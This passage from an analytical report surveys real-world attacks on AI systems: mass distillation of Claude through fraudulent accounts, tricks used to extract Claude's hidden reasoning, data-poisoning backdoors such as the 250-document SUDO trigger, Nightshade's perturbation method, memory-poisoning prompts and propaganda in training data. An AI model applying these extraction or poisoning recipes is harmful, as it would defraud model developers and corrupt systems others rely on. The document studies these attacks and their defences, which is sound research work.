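where p is the probability that the weaker model gives to that answer. Zou's jailbreak attack minimises a similar loss by changing the prompt, whereas distillation changes the weights. The copier computes gradients, as every developer does in training, but only on their own model.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was distilling American models and using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection, according to Taipei Times (2026). Google reported a rise in distillation attempts the same day. It cited one involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, as Lawfare notes.

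Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skills in programming, reasoning and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and Anthropic believes DeepSeek used Claude to learn how to steer conversations away from topics censored in China. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

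In September, Anthropic described further campaigns. These are its counts from both reports:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
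| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The numbers can't be fairly ranked because they cover such different periods, and they include uses other than collecting answers. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Anthropic also described ways of collecting Claude's answers without writing prompts. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as their own models' output, and kept some for training. SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded. MiniMax allegedly ran a reselling service through a shell company to collect customers' conversations.

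None of this required breaking into the company that owned the model. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reports that Google calls this theft through legitimate access routes. A thief who stole the weights would have the entire model, could run it without an account and could compute gradients on it. A company that distils the model gets only a sample of its behaviour, and still needs a capable model of its own and enough computing power to train it. Encryption and staff checks help protect the weights from theft, but they don't stop a paying customer from saving the model's answers.

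### The accused and the evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In April, a White House memo accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

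When critics said Moonshot's Kimi K3 model was a copy, an executive attributed its performance to original design work, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. A day later, President Trump's science adviser accused the company of stealing American technology. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that a Moonshot employee pointed out that Anthropic's Fable 5 had become public only two weeks before K3. Two weeks is far too short to train such a model from scratch, but a developer can add distilled answers in a brief final stage of training. Experts quoted by Shen made the stronger objection that the officials had given no evidence.

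The US government set out its case in September in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. Some of the details are doubtful. The advisory lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 first came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't appear until September 2025. DeepSeek might have used some of these later models for updates, but not for the original R1. The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Anthropic's report from the same month says Moonshot targeted the older Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

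Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which led to individual researchers. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it used the accusations to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The accused companies have an interest in denying the accusations.

Better independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material. These documents show that the practice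 is common and fairly open, but they don't confirm the secret campaigns or the number of accounts.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering and model design. Distillation itself is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. Paying for accounts with stolen cards is a crime.

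### Ordinary questions from thousands of accounts

Some research defences look for unusual queries. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how much each query differs from an account's earlier ones. It raises an alarm if these differences don't follow the bell curve that its developers expect from normal use. This can catch an attacker who sends artificial inputs chosen to probe the target's decision boundary. It has much less to detect when a company copies a model by asking it for help with ordinary programming tasks.

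Copying through queries is hardest to defend against when a company passes on its own customers' requests, because those requests come from ordinary users. Bought transcripts are harder still to defend against, since the buyer sends no queries to the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks easier to stop than the trade in transcripts.

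Limits on each account don't help much either. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the figures from the June letter, which partly overlap with the September count. Almost 25,000 accounts had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in 45 days, an average of about 26 per account per day, which is ordinary for a programmer. At the campaign's later peak, more than 3,500 accounts had nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of at most about 860 each. A limit low enough to stop that would also affect businesses whose software uses Claude all day.

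A company can see the pattern by comparing accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is not evidence of copying, but tens of thousands of variants from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. The agencies' advisory recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person would need. It also urges companies to share what they find, because the accounts may be spread over several cloud services.

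These signs often lead to a reseller, whose other customers may just want a chatbot they can't buy in their own country. Anthropic therefore tries to trace the traffic to a particular organisation, and it can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. Closing accounts one group at a time is less effective. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

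A company can also make its model's answers less useful for training. Copiers especially want the model's reasoning, because a model learns more from a worked solution than from the final result. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Attackers responded with techniques closer to those in research papers. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting the reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek instead took the coded reference to the hidden reasoning that Claude's interface returned, pasted it into a new conversation, and got Claude to write the reasoning out. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing the messages that come before the reasoning, a common step in such tricks.

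The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This could harm a legitimate customer whom the company suspects by mistake. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies check the answers' quality to detect such measures and switch routes when one is blocked.

Some evidence suggests that the defences are working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, says Z.AI missed its planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One anonymous source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same source expected new American limits on overseas computing power to delay the model further. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week and said it performed as well as models about three times its size.

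## Tampering with training data, including by artists

An outsider can try to poison a model by publishing text or pictures that a developer might train on. Unlike a company that copies a chatbot, the attacker needs no account and sends no queries, because developers collect much of their data from the public web. But attackers usually can't tell whether a developer has collected their material, and they have to wait for a model trained on it to appear.

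### Wrong captions and altered pictures

The simplest method is to label examples wrongly. Someone who wants an image generator to draw cats when users ask for dogs can post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. The attacker has to get these into the training data but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested this on a generator they trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures. An average of 2,260 of these related to each concept they attacked. With 500 mislabelled pictures, human judges thought 82% of the generator's images for the attacked concept looked wrong, and with 1,000 this rose to 98%. The researchers also attacked three well-known open generators that had already learned each concept from about 986,000 pictures. When they updated these models with 100,000 new pictures, 1,000 mislabelled ones still succeeded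 more than 90% of the time. The update probably favoured the attacker, since it contained far fewer correct pictures of each concept than the original training data.

Developers can look for captions that don't match their pictures. One such filter caught 89% of the mislabelled examples but also flagged 10% of ordinary ones. An attacker can evade this kind of filter by keeping the correct caption and computing small changes to the picture, so that people still see a dog but the model's internal features for the picture resemble those for a cat.

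Suppose a model reduces every picture to one number, 0 for a typical dog and 10 for a typical cat, and learns the word "dog" as the average number for pictures with that caption. A hundred ordinary dog photos give an average of 0. Adding 25 dog photos altered to score 10 raises the average to 2, although every caption is correct. Real generators learn through many small changes to their weights, but altered pictures can shift those weights in a chosen direction, much as they shift the average here. To work out how to alter the pictures, the attacker needs a model with features similar to the target's, as in a transfer attack.

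### The 250-document experiment

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used a cruder method on language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes planting a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, this trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. Writing such documents requires no gradients or knowledge of the model.

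The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models more training text. For every size of model, 250 of the attacker's documents were enough, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which was 260 billion tokens long. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, for instance 0.1%, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

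A likely reason is that the trigger hardly occurs anywhere else, so the model learns nothing different about it from clean text. Clean text would contradict a false claim about a well-known subject much more often.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is also fairly harmless. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce flawed code or bypass safeguards. Souly and colleagues did get Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, but they did so by poisoning the data used for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. An outsider can't reach fine-tuning data just by publishing web pages, and might have to infiltrate a contractor that supplies it.

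The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, which a real attacker can't do. Anthropic considers getting documents into the data the attacker's main difficulty, and points out that anyone who could guarantee that a single web page was included could make that page longer. An earlier study by Carlini and colleagues, which Souly's team cite, estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so attackers may be able to overcome this difficulty.

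### Tay

The best-known early real attack was on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) recounts that a post on the forum 4chan soon encouraged people to bombard Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Within 16 hours of its release, Tay had posted more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive, and Microsoft suspended it.

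Some of the abuse had nothing to do with learning, because Tay had a "repeat after me" function that made it post whatever a user typed. But Tay also produced abuse without being told what to say. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler". The people behind the campaign needed only Twitter accounts and could see immediately what worked, unlike someone who posts poisoned pages for a future model.

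### Propaganda in search results

A chatbot can repeat a false article because the article was in its training data or because it found the article in a web search. An article can affect search results soon after it goes online. The developer can stop this by blocking the site, but removing text that a model has learned is much harder.

Reports about the Pravda network often confuse training data with what chatbots find when they search. Pravda is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing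 Democracy said this happened because the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. Meduza (2025) also referred to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quoted was about "retrieved data", meaning search results.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating them in Britain and Switzerland to collect 416 answers. The chatbots supported the false claim in 5% of the answers and cited a Pravda site in 8%. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Ten of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report or closely matched obscure claims on Pravda sites, so ordinary users would probably see such links even less often. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for not separating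 answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

Almost all the Pravda links appeared in Copilot's answers to the obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that a search returns whatever else is available. They see little evidence of "grooming", the deliberate seeding of false claims for chatbots to pick up. But the two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles can fill such gaps on purpose. The study acknowledges that data voids can be artificial.

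### Propaganda in training data

It is harder to find out what a model has learned from propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the Common Crawl web archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These pages are still a tiny part of an archive that adds about 2 billion pages a month, and developers filter it before training.

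DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, then gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of various articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. The results varied widely:

- The test could not cover most Pravda articles, because they appeared after the model's data ended in December 2023.
- The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
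- The model didn't reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, had mostly reached the archive as empty pages. The sites load their text with a script, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts.

A model that can recite an article doesn't necessarily treat the article's claims as true when a user asks about them. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the 250-document experiment to show how few documents this requires. That experiment trained a model to react to a rare trigger, which is very different from changing what a model says about Ukraine.

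In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues give better evidence that propaganda can change a model's answers. They found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in a public training collection, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had written or coordinated. They then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on more such material. After 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had made no difference.

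The team also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Human judges, who didn't know which was which, found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75% of comparisons. This doesn't prove that state media caused the difference, since other Chinese text may also be more favourable. Messing, a member of the team, repeated the comparison with newer models in 2026 and found the same pattern.

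The Chinese state publishes this material mainly for people to read, so its effect on models may be unintended. The effect could be larger in languages with little other text online. State media account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Some developers try to remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data, partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects.

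### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Some businesses try to influence AI assistants through the assistants' memory rather than through training or search. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saves this may favour the company in later conversations.

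Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it changes only one user's saved memories, which the user can delete. Unlike instructions hidden in a web page, the text arrives as the user's own request. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. They could use free, ready-made tools, including one advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft found that success varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't say how many people clicked or how many recommendations changed.

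### Glaze and Nightshade

None of these campaigns needed gradients, but many artists have used tools that do. Someone can imitate an artist's style by further training an open image generator on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (2023) introduced a free tool that alters pictures before the artist posts them, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong style. The tool works best when most of the imitator's training pictures have been altered.

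Nightshade, from the same group at the University of Chicago, is meant to damage the original generator for everyone who uses it. Its developers want to discourage companies from ignoring artists' requests not to train on their work. To make "dog" produce cats, the method works as follows:

1. The software chooses captions closely related to dogs, along with the real photos they describe.
2. It asks an open image generator for "a photo of a cat".
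3. It changes each dog photo in small steps until the model's features for it resemble those of a generated cat.

In the last step, the software uses gradients to minimise

|F(x + δ) − F(a)|² + α · max(v − p, 0)

Here x is the dog photo, δ is the change to it and a is the cat picture. F gives a picture's features in the open model. v estimates how visible the change is to people, and p is the limit on v. If v exceeds p, the second part adds a penalty scaled by α. Shan's team ran 500 steps for each picture, which took an average of 94 seconds on one graphics card.

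In tests, 50 Nightshade pictures had a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 pictures had a success rate above 84%. The rate was still 72–90% when 200 pictures computed on one model were used to poison another, so an artist doesn't need a copy of the company's model. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled images of puppies and huskies. A filter that caught 89% of mislabelled pictures caught only 47% of the Nightshade ones, and removing those hardly reduced the attack's success.

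Poisoning a commercial generator would take many more pictures. Shan and colleagues found that they needed about 2% as many poisoned pictures as there were clean pictures related to a concept. If that holds for larger collections, a concept with 240,000 clean pictures would take 4,800 poisoned ones. One artist is unlikely to post that many, but thousands of users might do so together if they targeted the same concept and a developer collected their pictures. The team also showed that poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each degraded a generator's images in general. Those 25,000 poisoned pictures would be about a fifth of the data if the update again contained 100,000 clean ones.

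People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and University of Chicago Magazine reports almost seven million downloads of Glaze. These figures can count the same person more than once, and they don't measure how many altered pictures people posted.

### Removing the protection

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer could clean altered pictures before training on them. The software learns from publicly available examples what the changes look like, then identifies altered pictures and removes the changes. It recognised pictures altered with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster was a doctoral student. The researchers wanted to warn artists that tools like Nightshade might not protect them, and they share the code only on request and for research.

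A developer who can restore the altered pictures can train on them, which also weakens a fallback argument for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues had suggested that even a developer who could detect the pictures would have to leave them out of the training data, which is what the artists want.

Removing such changes may not require special software. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested ordinary AI image editors on six protection schemes. A simple text prompt was enough to remove the protective changes, and worked better than earlier attacks designed for the purpose.

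The developers can update their tools. They changed Glaze in version 2.1 to resist a new attack, according to the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade*. But an update doesn't protect copies that someone has already collected. A company can keep an old picture until a better method of removing the protection comes out, so the protection has to withstand future methods too.

It is unclear whether Nightshade has harmed any deployed image generator. Shan's team tested it only on models they had trained or updated themselves. Damage to a commercial model might also be hard for outsiders to see, because the company could notice it before release and go back to an earlier version.

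### Gradients at the press of a button

Researchers have put the method into a free program, so artists don't have to pay a specialist or learn to compute the changes themselves. At the speed of Nightshade's tests, a computer takes about two hours and 40 minutes to alter 100 pictures, and the artist spends very little time on the work. The researchers also offer a free web version of Glaze for people whose computers can't run it, Fu reports in an article for the university's computer science department.

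Artists give up so little by using these tools that the tools can be worth using even if they have only a small chance of working. Because artists are posting their own work, they don't need feedback from the model or a supply of new accounts. Nobody punishes them if a picture fails to poison a model, whereas a spammer whose altered picture fails may lose the account. The main risk is that artists trust the protection too much and publish pictures they would otherwise have kept offline.

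## What the cases have in common and how complete the record is

The table sets what research papers usually give the attacker beside what field attackers have had and done.

| Target | What papers assume | What field attackers had and did | Gradients in the field | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing detectors | A similar logo model, and signs of which pages get through | Image editors; they blurred, cropped, restyled or removed logos | None shown | Weak: pages survive, but their makers are unknown |
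| Image filters on social platforms | Many queries with clear verdicts | Bulk and stolen accounts; they added noise, rotated pictures or covered parts | None found | Fairly good, but only for two Chinese platforms in 2018 |
| Malware and intrusion detectors | The weights, a substitute model or a score | Packing tools, pasted news text, messages to AI analysts | None known | Fair for malware, poor for network traffic |
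| Road signs and face checks | The weights or a similar model, and a printed pattern | Cones and eggs; stolen photos and a replaced camera feed | None known | Good for prosecuted fraud, poor for road signs |
| Chatbots | An open model on which to compute a suffix | Cover stories, stolen keys, pooled accounts, altered open models | Only in retraining open models | Good for hosted chatbots, poor for private use of open models |
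| AI agents | The weights or a score for the injected text | Plain instructions in web pages, bug reports and packages | None known | Fair for single cases, poor for overall numbers |
| Copying a model | A limited number of well-chosen queries | Thousands of accounts and mostly ordinary requests | Yes, on the copier's own model | Mixed: detailed accusations from competitors, some public documents |
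| Training data | Control of part of the data, sometimes a similar model | Abusive messages, mass-produced articles, artists' protection tools | Yes, in Glaze and Nightshade | Good for use of the tools, poor for their effects |

Three rows involve gradients, but only Glaze and Nightshade use them as most papers do, to find changes that will mislead a model. People who retrain open models and companies that distil chatbots use gradients to train their own models.

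### When field attackers compute gradients

One possible explanation is that attackers compute gradients when they have the weights, when a ready-made tool can compute them, or when failed attempts have no consequences. All three conditions hold for someone who retrains an open model at home. They also hold for the artists if the weights of a similar model count, since no artist has the weights of a company's private generator. Distillation fits less well because the copier has its own model's weights and ordinary training software but loses accounts when the chatbot's owner notices.

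The explanation accounts less well for attackers who could have computed gradients and apparently didn't. Anyone could download Yahoo's image detector, yet Yuan's team found no computed adverts on Tieba or Weibo. Cylance stored its scanner's weights on customers' computers, and Google had published the weights of a model that Gmail used. A malware author could have tested files against either model offline, without limit or penalty, but no criminal is known to have computed an attack on either. If any one of the three conditions were enough, such attacks should have been common.

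These attackers also had easier methods, such as packing a file or rotating a picture. The artists have no easier method, because blurring or covering a picture would spoil it for their audience. The altered open models are even more informative, because retraining was the most common method only until a new tool made abliteration easy. People who altered models still had the weights, free attempts and retraining software, but many chose abliteration, which doesn't need gradients. So the three conditions make gradient methods practical, but attackers also need a reason to prefer them to something simpler.

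With that addition, the explanation fits all eight rows, as expected, since it was built from them. A better test would be whether criminals use a computed tool that works better than the usual tricks and sells for the same price. If they could buy one and ignored it, the explanation would be wrong. The explanation also relies heavily on the words "none known", so it depends on how much of what attackers do becomes public.

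### Two catalogues of AI incidents

When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They concluded that few reported incidents involve the kinds of attack found in research papers. But both keywords are researchers' terms, and a journalist describing a fraudster who fooled a face check might use neither.

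Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, used the database's categories instead of keywords. Of 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, they kept the 320 that involved 47 AI companies in their study. Model theft and adversarial examples belonged to categories that made up less than 10% of the incidents. More than half of the AI security and safety papers they examined from four leading security conferences were about adversarial examples, poisoning or model extraction.

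Part of that contrast comes from the collections' different purposes. Journalists, users and researchers submit incidents to the database, which covers many kinds of harm, including discrimination and misinformation. Journalists can easily notice and report a chatbot's false statement, but they are unlikely to cover a spam picture that gets past a filter, even if someone spent a day computing it.

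MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the Chinese tax fraud, specifically covers attacks on AI. MITRE (2021), a non-profit American research organisation, launched it with 13 case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 42 that November. EC-Council, which trains security professionals, gives a later total of 57.

The totals include both real attacks and realistic exercises by hired testers (MITRE, 2024), so 57 is an upper limit on the number of real attacks recorded. Some of the growth came from a MITRE project that added more than 20 case studies, so it doesn't show that attacks are increasing at the same rate.

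Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. One real incident is enough for a grade of "realized", so the grade doesn't show how often attackers use the technique.

*MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reports that in October 2026 MITRE also added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents to ATT&CK, its older, general catalogue of hacking techniques. Attackers can carry out both using plain language.

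### What organisations say

Surveys could fill the gaps, but most have asked organisations about their worries and preparation rather than their losses. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations. Most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about adversarial machine learning, and their main worry was poisoning, according to Apruzzese's summary. Raff and colleagues note that only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to building more robust models.

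Many practitioners would not recognise an attack if they suffered one. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of the attacks on a list that included evasion and poisoning. The 2025 paper also states that cyberattacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. Even if true, that claim covers all kinds of attacks, not just computed ones.

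Kathrin Grosse, a security researcher, has led two of the larger surveys. In the first, practitioners who were asked about defences replied "Why do so?", which became the title of an early version of the paper. The survey also recorded cases of poisoning and evasion in the field. But when a practitioner reports that someone evaded a model, we can't tell from the report whether the attacker computed anything.

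*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports what 271 practitioners said outsiders could access in their AI projects. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. The conditions for black-box evasion existed in 34.6%. Grosse's team suggest that this limited access may partly explain why so few incidents become known. If so, lack of access prevents some attackers from computing gradients, and their behaviour would change if companies gave outsiders more access.

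The participants may have underestimated that access because they could describe only the routes they knew about. The sample came largely from Europe and North America, and the team recruited some participants through personal contacts and online communities.

The survey also asked participants how likely they thought they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. This question matters most for judging how complete the record is. The answers centred on 50, with quartiles near 25 and 75, and Grosse's team decided they contained too little information to analyse.

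The most recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), again interviewed people in industry. It aimed to test whether a background in security, machine learning or privacy affects how concerned they are, and whether company policies cover these attacks. Such answers help explain what companies prepare for, but they can't supply the missing count of attacks.

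### How an attack goes unrecorded

A computed attack enters the public record only if several things happen:

chance of a record = chance that the victim notices × keeps the input × recognises the computation × publishes

Each factor is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chances are 10%, 50%, 20% and 10%. Their product is 0.1%, so 1,000 independent attacks would lead to one published case on average, with a 37% chance of none at all. With 10,000 attacks, the chance of none falls below one in 20,000. An empty record would therefore be good evidence against very widespread use but poor evidence against hundreds of attacks. Even the evidence against widespread use would be weaker if the 10,000 attacks all came from one tool whose traces nobody knew how to recognise.

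Crude attacks are also overrepresented in the record. Anyone can see that a logo is blurred, so the chance of recognising the method is close to 100%, compared with 20% for the computed attack in this example. Even if victims noticed both equally often, the crude attack would be about five times as likely to enter the record.

Successful evasions are hard to notice because the detector labels the file or page harmless, and nobody has a reason to look again. In Apruzzese's phishing study, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages in a month, but the researchers looked through only 4,600, all of which it had marked as uncertain.

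Victims who notice an attack may have no evidence left to examine. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what companies should record when someone attacks an AI agent. They point out that the text an attacker plants may be gone after the incident. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory may remain undetected for longer. The Act also doesn't specify which details of tool use or memory the logs must include. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping an unalterable copy of everything the agent read, but they acknowledge the conflict with privacy law and the cost of storage.

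Even an investigator who has the input may be unable to tell whether the attacker computed it or made an educated guess. Apruzzese and colleagues mention forensic methods that might eventually help, but when they wrote, they considered proving either extremely difficult.

Publication is mostly voluntary. The AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a successful attack counts only if it leads to harm as the Act defines it. The duty began to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that there were still no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents. Outsiders who find a weakness may not know whom to tell. Of the 264 AI companies that Piao's team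 checked, 96 had no public channel for reporting flaws.

Searches tend to find what the searchers already know about, as with the web scans for familiar injection phrases. The search for computed adverts on Tieba and Weibo is more convincing because its software missed only 2% of computed images in a test. If it misses each such image independently, the chance of it missing all three out of three is about 1 in 125,000. That estimate applies only to images like those in the test, but most other searches have no known detection rate.

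### Traces that would surface anyway

Attacks are easier to hide than markets, because people who sell criminal tools have to advertise them, support their customers and trust strangers. Researchers have found adverts for programs that hide instructions in emails, toolkits that replace a phone's camera feed, and crypters that disguise malware. The descriptions of these tools don't mention gradients, though a seller whose method reliably beat a well-known detector would have good reason to advertise it.

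Investigators also recover a good deal of what attackers use. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 publicly reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. Although these were not attacks on AI systems, they show what kind of evidence becomes public. The site rates 146 as confirmed, on evidence such as recovered prompts, providers' records or malware that calls a language model. By its own account, its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers, so many would be unknown if one company had stayed silent.

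Recovered malware is weaker evidence of whether an attacker used gradients than recovered prompts are of whether an attacker used AI. Attackers compute the changes to a file on their own machines and send only the finished file, which doesn't contain the program that chose the changes. Police who seize a developer's computer might find that program. The seizures and arrests covered here turned up face-changing software, phone lines and forged documents, but most concerned fraud against identity checks, where attackers didn't need to compute such changes because they could replace the camera feed.

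The known uses of gradients left traces. Public sites host thousands of altered open models, artists' tools have download counts, and Chinese researchers have described distillation in papers. This suggests widespread use of gradients tends to become visible. However, most of the people involved had little reason to hide what they did. A government hacking group that built a tool for its own use wouldn't advertise it or publish its results.

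Sceptics of computed attacks can therefore reasonably conclude that crude methods often work and that criminals have no large, open trade in gradient-based evasion. They can't tell from the record how often such evasion happens, or rule out that a capable group uses it privately. Pustozerova and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, but they cited Apruzzese's paper and Grosse's survey rather than new cases, so their statement adds no new evidence.

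Those who suspect hidden attacks are right that the record has gaps, but the gaps don't show that such attacks happened. Inferring attacks from missing records would support belief in any attack that leaves no trace. They can justify preparing for computed attacks by how feasible and harmful these would be, as Pustozerova's team do, but not by claiming that these attacks must already be common.

A lack of recorded attacks is better evidence that none happened when someone could have seen them. The evidence is strongest for hosted chatbots, whose owners can read every prompt, and weaker for phishing. It is almost worthless for road signs, because nobody routinely collects stickers from them to check.

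## Why research papers assume stronger attackers

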